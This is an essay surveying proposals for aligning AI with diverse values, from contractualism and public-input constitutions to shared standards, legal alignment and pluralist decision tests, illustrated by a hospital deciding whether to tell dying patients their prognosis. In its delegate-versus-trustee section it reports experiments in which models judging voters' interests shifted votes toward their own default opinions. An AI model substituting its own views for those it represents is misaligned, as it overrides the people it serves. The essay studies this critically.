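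*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's earlier paper, draws on Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. This works well for things that can be divided. If a hospital has promised one family 30 minutes with an interpreter and another 90, but has only 60, it should give them 15 and 45. A prognosis can't be divided, but a lottery could give each person a chance in proportion to their claim. If the father's claim were three times as strong as his daughter's, he would have a 75% chance of hearing the truth. Hardly anyone would want a doctor to decide that way, which suggests that a strong claim over one's own life sometimes overrides a weaker one entirely.

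Step 5 is the most doubtful. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles don't determine how they apply in particular cases. Suppose a fair process produces the principle "respect patients' wishes about information". The father has never asked for his prognosis, but he keeps asking the nurses whether to book a summer holiday. Two people who fully accept the principle could disagree about what he wishes. The process could rule on such cases, as courts do, but then it would have to continue for as long as the assistant was in use.

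A fair process might also produce an unfair result. In a 2022 essay on justice and AI, Gabriel argued that some AI systems must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights, and promote fair outcomes, especially for the worst-off. These demands can conflict. If a fair process adopted a policy that served poor patients badly, the hospital would have to choose between following that policy and serving those patients better.

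### Working out what people would agree to

Contractualism bases right conduct on what people would agree to under suitable conditions. People cannot deliberate together every time an assistant gets a message, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreement people would have reached. In their version, everyone who joins the agreement must expect to be better off than without it.

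Methods for finding principles people can accept vary in the resources they require. The most demanding is negotiation among real people, as in a citizens' assembly. A system can also simulate a negotiation among the people affected, or predict what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule. The least demanding method is to apply an existing rule that stands in for a past agreement, using the rule's purpose to identify exceptions. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. Enforcing the ban would serve nobody if every affected neighbour had agreed to a late New Year's Eve party.

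Levine and colleagues suggest a formula for choosing between methods. The value of an arrangement is the product of everyone's gains compared with having no agreement, and the system picks the method with the highest expected value after subtracting a penalty for the effort of using it. Suppose one disclosure policy would leave patients 6 units better off and relatives 1, while another would leave each group 3 better off. The first has the larger sum, but the second is the ideal bargain because it has the larger product, 9 against 6. If a simulated negotiation would find the second policy with a penalty of 4, and a simple rule would lead to the first with a penalty of 0.5, the system picks the rule, which scores 5.5 against 5.

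That result depends on the units. If we measured the patients' gains in units half as large, the products would double to 18 and 12, and negotiation would score higher, by 14 to 11.5, although nothing in the hospital had changed. The product alone would rank the policies the same way in either unit, but the formula also subtracts a cost, which doesn't double. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make their idea precise.

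They also tested four models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it is out of reach. In half the cases, following the usual rule was right. In the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models that simulated a negotiation got nearly everything right but wrote the most text, which made them slower and more expensive. Models that looked for a rule cost less but often failed the cases where breaking it was right. Models told to choose a method first came out in between on both cost and accuracy. The researchers wrote the cases and decided the right answers by the contractualist standard, so the experiment shows that models can apply the method, but not that the colleague would really have agreed.

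Mutual benefit also favours people who can more easily walk away. A family in a town with one hospital is better off under almost any disclosure policy than with no hospital, so it would sign a contract that it had good reason to resent. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. Impartial people would not give the family worse terms because it lacks alternatives. But their agreement is harder to calculate, because they have to judge which reasons are good, and multiplying the parties' gains doesn't do that.

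### Asking people directly

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang et al., 2024) describes how the results became a *constitution*, a list of principles in ordinary language that developers train a model to follow. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, and a model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and was about as capable. The participants agreed on a great deal, but their opinion groups split over a proposal to put the common good above individual rights and another to put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the researchers dropped both.

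In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, which helps small groups write a shared statement. Each member writes an opinion, a language model drafts several group statements, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then criticise the winning draft and the system revises it. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, though preferring a statement is not the same as agreeing to live under it as a rule.

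In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank answers to contentious requests. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the spec, and OpenAI revised some passages where they didn't.

A ranking doesn't show why someone prefers an answer, so the same choice can support quite different principles. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The rater preferred the longer of two puzzled replies and explained in writing that the other sounded snarky. The ranking alone might have suggested a principle in favour of detail.

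Bell and colleagues used a language model to turn such explanations into general principles, grouped the similar ones, and kept those that best predicted people's choices. They added principles from a survey that asked people what rules AI should follow, because people commenting on chatbot answers seldom mention problems that chatbots rarely cause. The final constitution had ten principles, five from each source. Of 51 people who compared it with a constitution inferred from choices alone, 41 preferred it for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, those from the new constitution did no better overall than the others and scored slightly lower on fairness.

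The comparison doesn't isolate the value of reasons, because the new constitution also drew on the survey. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new constitution, and those themes were much more common in the survey than in the raters' explanations. The survey may therefore explain most of that preference. Bell and colleagues warn that their scores are not votes and that developers should have the people concerned discuss and ratify any such constitution before using it.

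Companies have not made public input binding in this way. Anthropic added one principle from the 2023 exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Its staff led the writing of the much longer constitution published in January 2026. Under that constitution, Claude should act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept and be wary of flattening the world's diversity, which is close to the contractualist ideal. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant should by default take an objective point of view and describe the significant positions on a contested question fairly. The public has no vote on either document. The companies decide what to ask, whom to ask and which answers to adopt, so the participants have not authorised anything in Pitkin's formalistic sense.

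### People outside the agreement

There may be no principles that everyone accepts, so these accounts look for agreement among reasonable people. Gabriel wants the process to include the reasoned opinions of everyone willing to cooperate in it. For Rawls, reasonable people offer others fair terms and keep to them if the others do. A son who believes that God forbids telling his father the prognosis could count as reasonable, as long as he accepts that other families may do otherwise. If he insists that no hospital should tell any patient the prognosis, he falls outside the agreement, even though his belief about what God wants is the same.

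This test is better than one that excludes people for having unusual beliefs. But it assumes an answer to part of the dispute, since the son's whole complaint may be that families shouldn't each decide the matter for themselves. If "reasonable" means accepting that people are free and equal, we should expect reasonable people to converge on principles for free and equal people.

Daniel Bashir objects that Gabriel's framework starts from liberal-democratic categories. He contrasts it with the Chinese idea of *tianxia*, discussed by the philosopher Yuk Hui. Under *tianxia*, government drew its legitimacy from harmony with the cosmos rather than from fair procedure. People who thought this way might never ask whose values a technology should follow. This shows that the demand for fair procedure is not culturally neutral, but it doesn't provide another way to settle the hospital's policy when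 some patients believe in a cosmic order and others don't.

### Agreement that nobody gave

Both the veil of ignorance and simulated bargaining rely on agreements that never took place. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Someone who would have agreed to sell a house at a certain price last week isn't obliged to sell it at that price today.

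Sometimes hypothetical consent is the best we can do. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger because the stranger would surely agree, but that justification lapses once the patient wakes up and can answer. The father is awake, so an assistant that simulated his side of a negotiation using only what his daughter had typed would be guessing at something a doctor could ask him that afternoon.

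The philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished justification worked out alone from justification addressed to the people affected, who can contest it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) places simulated bargaining in a softer version of Habermas's programme, because simulated bargaining anticipates people's objections without hearing them. It also reports that current simulations fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. Better models might predict objections more accurately, but people affected who object in person can also refuse, or raise something nobody had thought of.

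Hypothetical agreement is therefore more useful for testing a policy than for authorising one. If the managers can't describe any fair conditions under which patients would accept their policy, they have a strong reason to drop it. If they can, the policy is worth putting to patients, who may still reject it.

### Voters or experts

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask why the people affected should choose the principles, rather than moral philosophers or other experts. They point out that training methods don't determine who should choose, since either experts or the public could write a chatbot's constitution or supply the ratings for RLHF.

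One argument for democracy is that it gets better results. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has a 40% chance. Experts could vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, so it is hard to use in a case for democracy that starts from doubt about whether moral questions have correct answers.

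Steingrüber and Baum find more promise in the argument that people should not have to live under standards they reject. They read this as a worry about coercion, and say that supporters of democratic alignment must show four things: that a system's alignment can coerce people, that such coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic process could justify it, and that experts cannot prevent it.

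An assistant that refuses to buy meat for its owner doesn't coerce anyone who can easily shop without it, but it does if people have no other way to shop. Experts could therefore prevent coercion by ensuring that people can always choose between differently aligned systems. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, likewise want many legitimate centres of oversight, and distinguish guidance that users have authorised from goals that others set for them. Such choice protects the daughter, who can open another chatbot, but does little for her father, who never chose the one she is using, or for patients who all have to live with the managers' policy.

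Experts may also justify a choice by a method some philosophers recommend, which is to choose the option with the highest *expected choiceworthiness*. This weights each moral theory's verdict by how likely the theory is to be true. Suppose an ethicist gives a 60% chance to a theory based on patients' rights and 40% to one based on family duty. Telling the patient scores 10 under the first theory and 0 under the second, asking him scores 8 and 4, and telling only the family scores 0 and 10. Asking him has the highest expected score, 6.4, against 6 for telling him and 4 for telling only the family, although neither theory ranks it first. An ethicist who gave the theories 30% and 70% would instead choose telling only the family, which would score 7 against 5.2 for asking him. Gabriel notes that people who use such methods still have to convince others who assign different, equally reasonable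 probabilities.

Democratic processes have to assume some values too. A fair vote treats people as equals, and a fair deliberation excludes threats. Someone might reasonably reject a particular process's rules, and the process can't justify them without circularity. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", too thin to regulate a system. What happened to the two proposals in Anthropic's exercise supports this worry. If developers fill in the rest themselves, they bring back the coercion that the process was supposed to justify.

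Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a mixture of public and expert input may work best, at least for some uses. For example, the public could supply the reasons that bear on a decision, and experts could add missing ones or veto others. In the hospital example, a doctor could veto the belief that bad news hastens death if the evidence was against it. But if an ethicist vetoed a family's duty to shield its elders, the ethicist would be deciding the question the families disagree about.

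## The view that AI should follow shared standards rather than mirror values

Several groups of researchers think an AI system needs a standard to act by, as an expert does when overruling a family. They treat people's values as evidence about how the system should act, or as part of the situation it faces, not as a target to match. Similarly, a court interpreter has to understand what both sides want, but pleasing them doesn't make her translation good. The researchers disagree about where the standard should come from.

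### Roles and settings

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers who say they align chatbots with human preferences mostly align them with criteria for a good assistant. Raters who help train a chatbot usually judge such things as how well a reply follows the instructions or whether it is harmful. A rater can judge that a reply would help the user without wanting such a reply herself. They call these assessments judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind", and treat the raters' choices only as data about the criteria.

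Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories, and most say yes. That is poor evidence that the chatbot should do it, because someone can enjoy a copied story and still think the copying wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto here. For judgements of harm, they would consider giving more weight to the views of the people who would be harmed, who also tend to know more about it. In the hospital case, that might mean people who have received a fatal prognosis themselves.

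Even one person's preferences make a poor target, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because they change in ways that don't always make them better informed. People learn to want what is available, and some deliberately take up a new way of life. When someone's earlier and later wishes conflict, as the father's might, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would turn to the ideal of a good assistant, which they describe roughly as follows:

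- It doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a wish in one situation carries over to another.
- It recognises that some choices are hard and helps the person make them, without pretending to know which option is best.
- It pays attention to the values behind a request, and lets them develop without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

An assistant like this wouldn't tell the daughter whether to tell her father. It would ask what he has said about his illness, whether anyone has asked him how much he wants to know, and what she fears would happen if he knew. The ideal helps the managers less, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge, because it describes how to assist one person.

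In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) also fit standards to settings, but they look at what communities actually approve of. For example, a comedy-writing assistant can say things that a customer-service assistant can't. In their theory, a *sanction* is anything people say or do to show approval or disapproval. A *norm* exists when a community, by general convention, encourages some behaviour or discourages its opposite. Norms are often arbitrary and change over time, and people follow many of them without being able to state them.

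Leibo and colleagues doubt that alignment is the right goal. They think societies work even though their members want different things, because members share ways of preventing and settling conflicts. If a society instead had one hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse, all disagreement would come down to misunderstanding, and a clever enough system could clear it up. When people want different things, trying to align them all, or an AI system with all of them, may mean that one group imposes its values on the others.

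Norms can differ from what people privately want. Suppose that on one ward, relatives scold any doctor who tells a patient he is dying, and the doctor's colleagues side with the relatives. Silence is then the norm on that ward, even if most patients want to know, as most did in Ghoshal and colleagues' Indian survey. A system that mirrored patients' wishes would recommend telling them, while one that followed the norm would recommend silence. The daughter's case is different because, according to Leibo and colleagues, what is appropriate within a family depends on that family's history, and one member can do a lot to change it. The assistant would have to ask her about that history.

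Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriate behaviour can be bad. In 1961, most staff at the American hospital preferred to hide a cancer diagnosis, so a doctor who revealed one may well have been acting inappropriately. An assistant that learned the hospital's norms would have got on well with the staff, but that would have given patients no reason to accept its advice. The theory explains how people live together while disagreeing, but not which ward's practice the managers should adopt.

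### The values behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan is also a core contributor to *Full-Stack Alignment*, which proposes *thick models of value*. These record why someone holds a value, how it relates to their other values and what it means in their community. A ranking of options leaves this out, so someone who puts career before relationships gets the same ranking whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. Written principles can include reasons, but they can also be slogans, and a system cannot reliably tell a slogan from the concern behind it.

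The paper compares a thick model to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence without dictating its content. It describes four kinds of restriction. Designers can require a value to be part of living well and not just a means to something else, which would exclude "acquiring wealth". They can require a connection to real situations or practices. They can check whether a value or norm serves the purpose of values and norms, such as helping people with different interests live together. Or they can ask whether one value improves on another from the point of view of the person who holds it. If honesty and tact conflict, for example, respect for the other person might explain when each should come first.

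The paper's example is work by Klingefjord and colleagues, who used a language model to interview people about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviews were meant to find out what people would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the words were kind or supportive. Asking which advice people preferred would have split them into two camps.

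In the hospital, one daughter might say "never tell him" and another "tell him today". If an interviewer asked each what she was watching for, both might say they didn't want their father to be alone when he understood. The assistant could then help them plan who should be in the room. A thick model would also guard the managers against a misleading measure. A hospital can easily count complaints, but a policy that minimised them would favour withholding the prognosis, because patients who never learn it don't complain that nobody told them. A record of what patients care about might include having time to say goodbye, which doesn't show up in the complaints.

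Finding a shared concern doesn't always end a disagreement, since two people can value both candour and comfort but rank them differently. The grammar is also less open than it sounds. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives "follow Biblical teachings" as an example of an ideological blanket statement that text-based methods risk collecting. But for some believers, obedience to God is part of living well, and an interviewer who kept looking for a kinder-sounding concern underneath would misrepresent them. *Full-Stack Alignment* also acknowledges that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

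### A floor that no culture can override

Kazeev and Phan, in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think AI shouldn't copy many of the values people hold. They cite surveys in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, and about 30% of adults worldwide believed that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. They argue that a system that faithfully encoded each group's views would offer a choice of biases rather than remove bias.

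They instead propose four minimum standards, arranged like a constrained optimisation problem. The objective is competence, meaning that the system solves the user's actual problem, and the constraints are factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The system looks for the most competent answer that satisfies all three constraints, and declines to answer if none does.

Making honesty a constraint rather than part of the objective matters when a lie would improve results. Suppose false hope would make a patient more likely to finish his treatment. A system that judged its answers only by their results would learn to lie to him. If the objective rewarded honesty as well as health, a large enough health benefit would still outweigh honesty. A constraint rules out the lie whatever the benefit. The system can still choose its framing, emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor does.

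Kazeev and Phan let language, formality and holidays vary freely above the floor of shared standards. They also let advice vary on what they call legitimate value trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism or direct against indirect communication. They count a disagreement as legitimate if no external benchmark makes one side clearly right and a system could take either side without breaking a constraint.

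Whether to tell the father probably counts as such a trade-off. The assistant could explain how families that decide together handle bad news, or suggest waiting until he asks. It couldn't write a fake letter from his doctor saying the scan was clear, just as Kazeev and Phan would let it draft a sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. If the father himself asked the assistant whether he was getting better, it could decline to answer or send him to his doctor, but it couldn't reassure him that he was.

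For the managers, Kazeev and Phan distinguish laws that require an omission from laws that require a false statement. If a country prohibits doctors from telling patients that they are dying, an assistant could comply by reading the rule as narrowly as the law allows and disclosing that the law limits what it says, though a patient might guess the prognosis from that notice. If the country required doctors to tell dying patients that they would recover, the assistant would have to stay silent, or the developer would have to choose between obeying and leaving the market.

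The floor is too low to exclude two views that Kazeev and Phan want excluded, support for hitting children and hostility to gay people. Hitting children at home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions, and 67 countries treat consensual gay sex as a crime, so a system could support either view while being accurate, honest and lawful. Kazeev and Phan reply that lawfulness means predictable rules that apply to everyone, not obedience to every statute, but a government can enforce a cruel law predictably. They also cite evidence that physical punishment harms children. That makes it bad advice for anyone whose goal is the child's health, but a parent whose goal is obedience might not be persuaded. To exclude these views, the floor would need a principle about rights or harm, and people disagree about those too.

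Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, would take more of the content of shared standards from law. They propose that AI systems follow the legal rules that would apply to a human doing the same thing, and that they use lawyers' methods for interpreting unclear rules. Law already sets different duties for different roles, and courts have tested it in real disputes. Kolt and colleagues call law a lower bound because it doesn't address many moral questions, and a system could obey every law and still behave badly.

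In the daughter's case, privacy law might determine whether the hospital's assistant may discuss her father's illness with her, but it probably wouldn't determine what she should tell him. The law would help the managers even less. If the 14 national codes that Abdulhameed and colleagues compared had the force of law, they would settle the managers' question in only two countries, and in opposite ways. The system would also need to know which jurisdiction's law applies. The candidates Kolt and colleagues list are the places where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. If a daughter has moved abroad and writes about her father in her home country, the laws of several of these places could apply at once.

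Some laws are also unjust. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system clearly shouldn't comply with laws that support slavery or genocide. They find less extreme cases harder, because a system that picks which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law. They suggest international human rights as one possible answer, which means judging the law by a further standard.

Impartial judgement might provide a shared standard. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, treats preferences as evidence, not as the final test, because a discriminatory policy can be popular. A language model has no class, family or nationality for Rawls's veil of ignorance to hide, but it has learned from descriptions of a vast range of lives. Neuman proposes that it might become impartial by combining many points of view, and calls the result a "view from everywhere".

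Neuman describes how researchers could test this. They could change the identities in a case while keeping the circumstances the same, or use invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, so that the model can't rely on familiar associations. For example, they could give the father a Korean name in one version and an English name in another. If he had said the same things about his illness in both, the advice should be the same. They could also present the managers' policy as one for Orins and Belans, then put the real groups back and see whether the model's verdict changed. The draft reports no results from these tests. Neuman also warns that a model may sound impartial because it averages its training texts, or because its developers rewarded inclusive language. For that reason, Neuman would use it only as an adviser.

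### Whose standard?

All these proposals face the objection that somebody has to choose the standard. If the developer decides what a good assistant is, whose approval makes behaviour appropriate, or what the minimum standards include, a family that disagrees can say that the developer has replaced the family's values with someone else's. Each group of researchers has a different reply.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the people affected should negotiate the standards for each role, which they expect to be much easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. Laukkonen and colleagues likewise want the standards for each model's role to come from fair deliberation among the people with a stake in it. This could plausibly solve part of the hospital's problem, since patients, relatives and doctors could probably agree that the assistant must never invent a test result. They are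 less likely to agree on whether it may withhold information from a patient, because they disagree about the roles themselves. Some think a good doctor tells the patient first, and others that a good doctor speaks to the family. Where negotiation fails, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely partly on what people would agree to, which has the usual weaknesses of hypothetical consent.

Leibo and colleagues could answer that nobody chooses what is appropriate. It develops from what many people approve and disapprove of, and no one person can change the norms among strangers. But the developer still chooses which community's norms the system learns, and some people's disapproval counts for more than others'. A senior doctor's disapproval probably shapes a hospital ward's norms more than a patient's does. *Full-Stack Alignment* replies that designers would fix only the form of values and leave the content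 open. But a restriction on form can exclude some content, as the example of obedience to God suggests.

Kazeev and Phan accept that their minimum standards come from a particular tradition, but they reply that each standard can be judged by something other than people's preferences. Claims can be judged by the facts, advice by its results, and honesty by whether speakers believe what they say. We can also check whether officials apply rules predictably.

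This is convincing for facts, since whether bad news makes patients die sooner doesn't depend on anyone's culture. It is less convincing for honesty and competence. Even if a benchmark can show that a doctor said something she didn't believe, it can't show that honesty should come before kindness. Competence has a similar problem, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which results count. The daughter is the user, and her goal may be to protect her father from information he wants.

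Kolt and colleagues have the best answer to the question of who decided the standards. In a democracy, the public has a recognised way to make and change laws, but not a company's principles. This answer is weaker in countries where the public has little say in the law, and a hospital group with branches abroad may work in some of them. Neuman largely concedes the objection and says there is no neutral way to decide how much each group's voice should count.

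The same objection applies to mirroring people's values, so it is no reason to prefer mirroring to shared standards. But it does show that each requirement in a standard needs its own defence. The managers can defend a ban on false test results to nearly everyone, but they can't defend a rule about silence in the same way, even if one standard includes both.

### Delegates and trustees

An assistant that uses a standard to judge someone's interests, even against their stated wishes, acts as a trustee rather than a delegate. In 1774 Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. The usual worry is that trustees may judge badly, and James Madison acknowledged that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm".

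In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay and colleagues tested what happens when a language model takes each role. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). Four models then voted on these voters' behalf on ten contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and on five where experts largely agree, such as keeping fluoride in drinking water. Each policy also had a version worded the opposite way.

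A model acting as a delegate predicted how the person would vote, while one acting as a trustee scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would do if the policy passed and if it failed. Depending on the prompt, the trustee gave either one short-term and one long-term score or a score for each five-year period over 30 years. The researchers combined the scores using different weights for the near and distant future, and the option with the higher total got the vote.

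One imaginary voter, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored a yes vote 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. If the short term has weight α and the long term 1 − α, yes scores higher whenever α is below 0.5. The trustee's vote for Maria therefore depends on how much weight the researchers give the short term.

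Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without mentioning a voter. On contested policies, these default views were more often liberal than conservative. The table shows how often the votes on those policies matched the default views when the trustee gave most weight to the long term.

| Model or group of voters | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
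| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republicans, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independents, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

Average support for increasing immigration across the four models rose from 59% to 92%. The shift wasn't universal. For example, Claude Sonnet opposed raising the minimum wage by default, but it voted that way slightly less often as a trustee (28%) than as a delegate (36%).

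Trustees also moved towards the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican voters' overall agreement with expert opinion rose from 68% to 87%. GPT-4o mini, however, agreed with experts less on average as a trustee, partly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off, in which trustees do better where experts agree but introduce the model's own bias where they don't. The experiment can't fully separate the two effects, because the models' default views almost always matched the experts'. A trustee that voted for its own opinion would also have seemed to become better informed. Separating the effects would require policies on which a model's default view conflicts with the expert consensus.

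The trustee prompts also covered only how a policy would affect the voter. Another imaginary voter, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who believes in self-reliance. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65, but as a trustee it voted for the pension because she would gain financially. A human trustee might also have considered what Margaret thinks a government should do, or how the pension would affect other people. So the experiment tests one narrow kind of trustee, and the two roles produce different votes partly because people's financial interests can conflict with their principles.

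The voters were also invented, so nobody can check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served their interests. If a model's idea of a Republican was a stereotype, the delegate's 19% might be too low and the shift to 62% too large. All the policies were American, and newer models have replaced the four in the study, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The result is still a useful warning about instructions, because the researchers told the models to consider people's long-term interests but mostly let the models decide what those were, and on most contested questions the votes moved towards what the models already favoured.

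Telling the hospital's assistant to do "what is best for the patient" would leave the same gap. The assistant would have to compare the father's distress this week with the value of knowing for the rest of his life, which may be only two months. A 30-year forecast is no use to him, and most of the long-term effects would fall on his family. If the managers want the assistant to act as a trustee, they have to specify what it should count as his good. Fulay and colleagues add that users should know when a system is acting as a trustee. The daughter could read a notice saying so, but her father, whose interests the assistant would be judging, might never see it.

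## Whether one system can be faithful to several cultures at once

Pluralists usually assume that one AI can be faithful to several cultures at once, while people who favour voting or shared standards usually expect that some people will have to compromise. They disagree partly because they have different tasks in mind. In principle, one AI can describe any number of value systems and speak from within each, and it can usually advise the people who hold them. But when it makes a decision for people with different values, it can be faithful to all of them only if some option is acceptable to all of them.

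### Describing, speaking, advising and deciding

A single system can accurately describe rival value systems without contradicting itself, just as an encyclopedia can report that one tradition forbids a dish and another allows it. Speaking from within a value system takes more skill, because the speaker has to reason about new cases as someone who holds it would. A good actor can still play two enemies in the same week, but experiments are needed to find out how well current models can do something similar.

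Advice looks harder, since the same adviser would have to tell different people to do opposite things. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined an Orthodox Jew who knows little about Jewish law and asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in it, what he should do. When the friend answers, both understand that he is stating the Orthodox position and not his own. Raz called this a *detached statement*. In *Detached Statements*, McBride (2017) analyses the advice as a demand for consistency: the man ought not to both intend to follow Orthodox law and fail to do what it requires. He can comply by following the law or by giving up the intention, and other norms still apply to him. By the same analysis, someone who intends to be a serial killer ought either to kill people or to drop the intention, and because of the norm against murder, he ought to drop it.

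An assistant can, without contradicting itself, advise one family that shields its elders from bad news and another that tells them everything. It can also refuse to help with something terrible and still describe everyone's values accurately.

This kind of advice has to start from a value system, and some people are between two. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) sent 20 models a message from someone who had belonged to one religion all their life and felt drawn to another. They did this for every ordered pair of 14 identities, including atheist and agnostic. Every model consistently encouraged some conversions more than others. The researchers don't call this bias, because some religions don't accept new members. They think a model could coherently encourage every conversion or question every one. Either policy would be even-handed, but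 a committed member of the old religion or the new one would probably give different advice.

Advice also becomes a kind of decision when it affects someone else, as in the daughter's case, or when the assistant carries it out.

### A test for shared decisions

Suppose an action is acceptable under a value system if it breaks none of that system's requirements, even if it is nobody's favourite. Let A*ᵢ* be the set of actions acceptable under system *i*. A decision is faithful to *n* systems if it belongs to A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ A*ₙ*, the set of actions acceptable under all of them.

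Suppose the hospital's patients and relatives hold four positions:

- Candour: patients have a right to their own medical information, which they may waive.
- Comfort: doctors shouldn't press bad news on someone who doesn't want it.
- Kinship: no patient should have to face such news without relatives who can take it on for him.
- Protection: nobody should prompt a sick person to think about dying.

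| Policy | Candour | Comfort | Kinship | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell every patient | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ask each dying patient how much he wants to know | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ask everyone on admission who should receive medical news | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tell only the relatives | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Candour, Comfort and Kinship share only one policy, which is to ask every patient on admission who should receive medical news. All four positions have no policy in common, because people who hold Protection think the question itself frightens patients. Without Candour, the other three share the policy of telling only the relatives. The conflict is therefore between Candour and Protection, and people who hold the other two positions could accept either policy.

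An empty result rules out only the options on the list. If family doctors asked every healthy adult the same question at routine check-ups, people in all four groups might accept it, because nobody would be prompting a sick person. The managers can't do this for patients who are already ill, but they have good reason to look for new options before deciding whom to disappoint.

They also need to compare all the sets together. If one system allows A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C, every pair shares an option but the three share none. (This can't happen if the options lie along a line and each system allows an unbroken stretch of it, as it might for how much of a prognosis doctors volunteer.)

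The test doesn't rank the options, so it avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem, but it often gives no answer. A decision can also pass the test and still be unjust, since people with four different value systems could all accept a rule that treats foreigners last.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends that AI policy use a similar kind of agreement, which legal scholars call an *incompletely theorized agreement*. It lets a community set aside a disagreement about theory when that disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) suggests human rights as a shared baseline, with more specific values added for particular communities. The managers' conflict would return when those values are added.

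### When dividing the decision helps

The managers could let each family follow its own position. This works if people care only about how their own family is treated. But someone who thinks that every patient has a right to know can't accept a policy that lets other families keep silent. Letting each family decide is another option that has to pass the same test as the others. It can also move the conflict into the family, where the father and daughter may disagree.

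American law on brain death shows what can happen when the rules differ by state. *The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021) describes a 13-year-old whom doctors in California declared brain dead in December 2013 after surgery. Her mother fought to keep her on life support, and she was moved to New Jersey, where the law has a religious exemption from brain death. Doctors there treated her as a living patient for the next four and a half years. According to HCPLive (2026), New Jersey is still the only state that offers families this exemption.

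The family got what it wanted because of the state border, but this raised new disputes. Wilkinson (2015), in *Reincarnation and discrimination*, points out that the statute covers only religious objections, so it discriminates against people who hold the same view of death for secular reasons. He argues that although a state might want few exemptions because intensive care is expensive, this is an equally good reason to refuse religious families. People who reject the exemption may also have to help pay for it.

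Dividing a decision removes a conflict when each part affects only people who accept how that part is settled. An assistant's choice of greeting can usually be divided this way. If the parts share a budget, or someone affected by one part disagrees with how it is settled, dividing the decision just moves the conflict.

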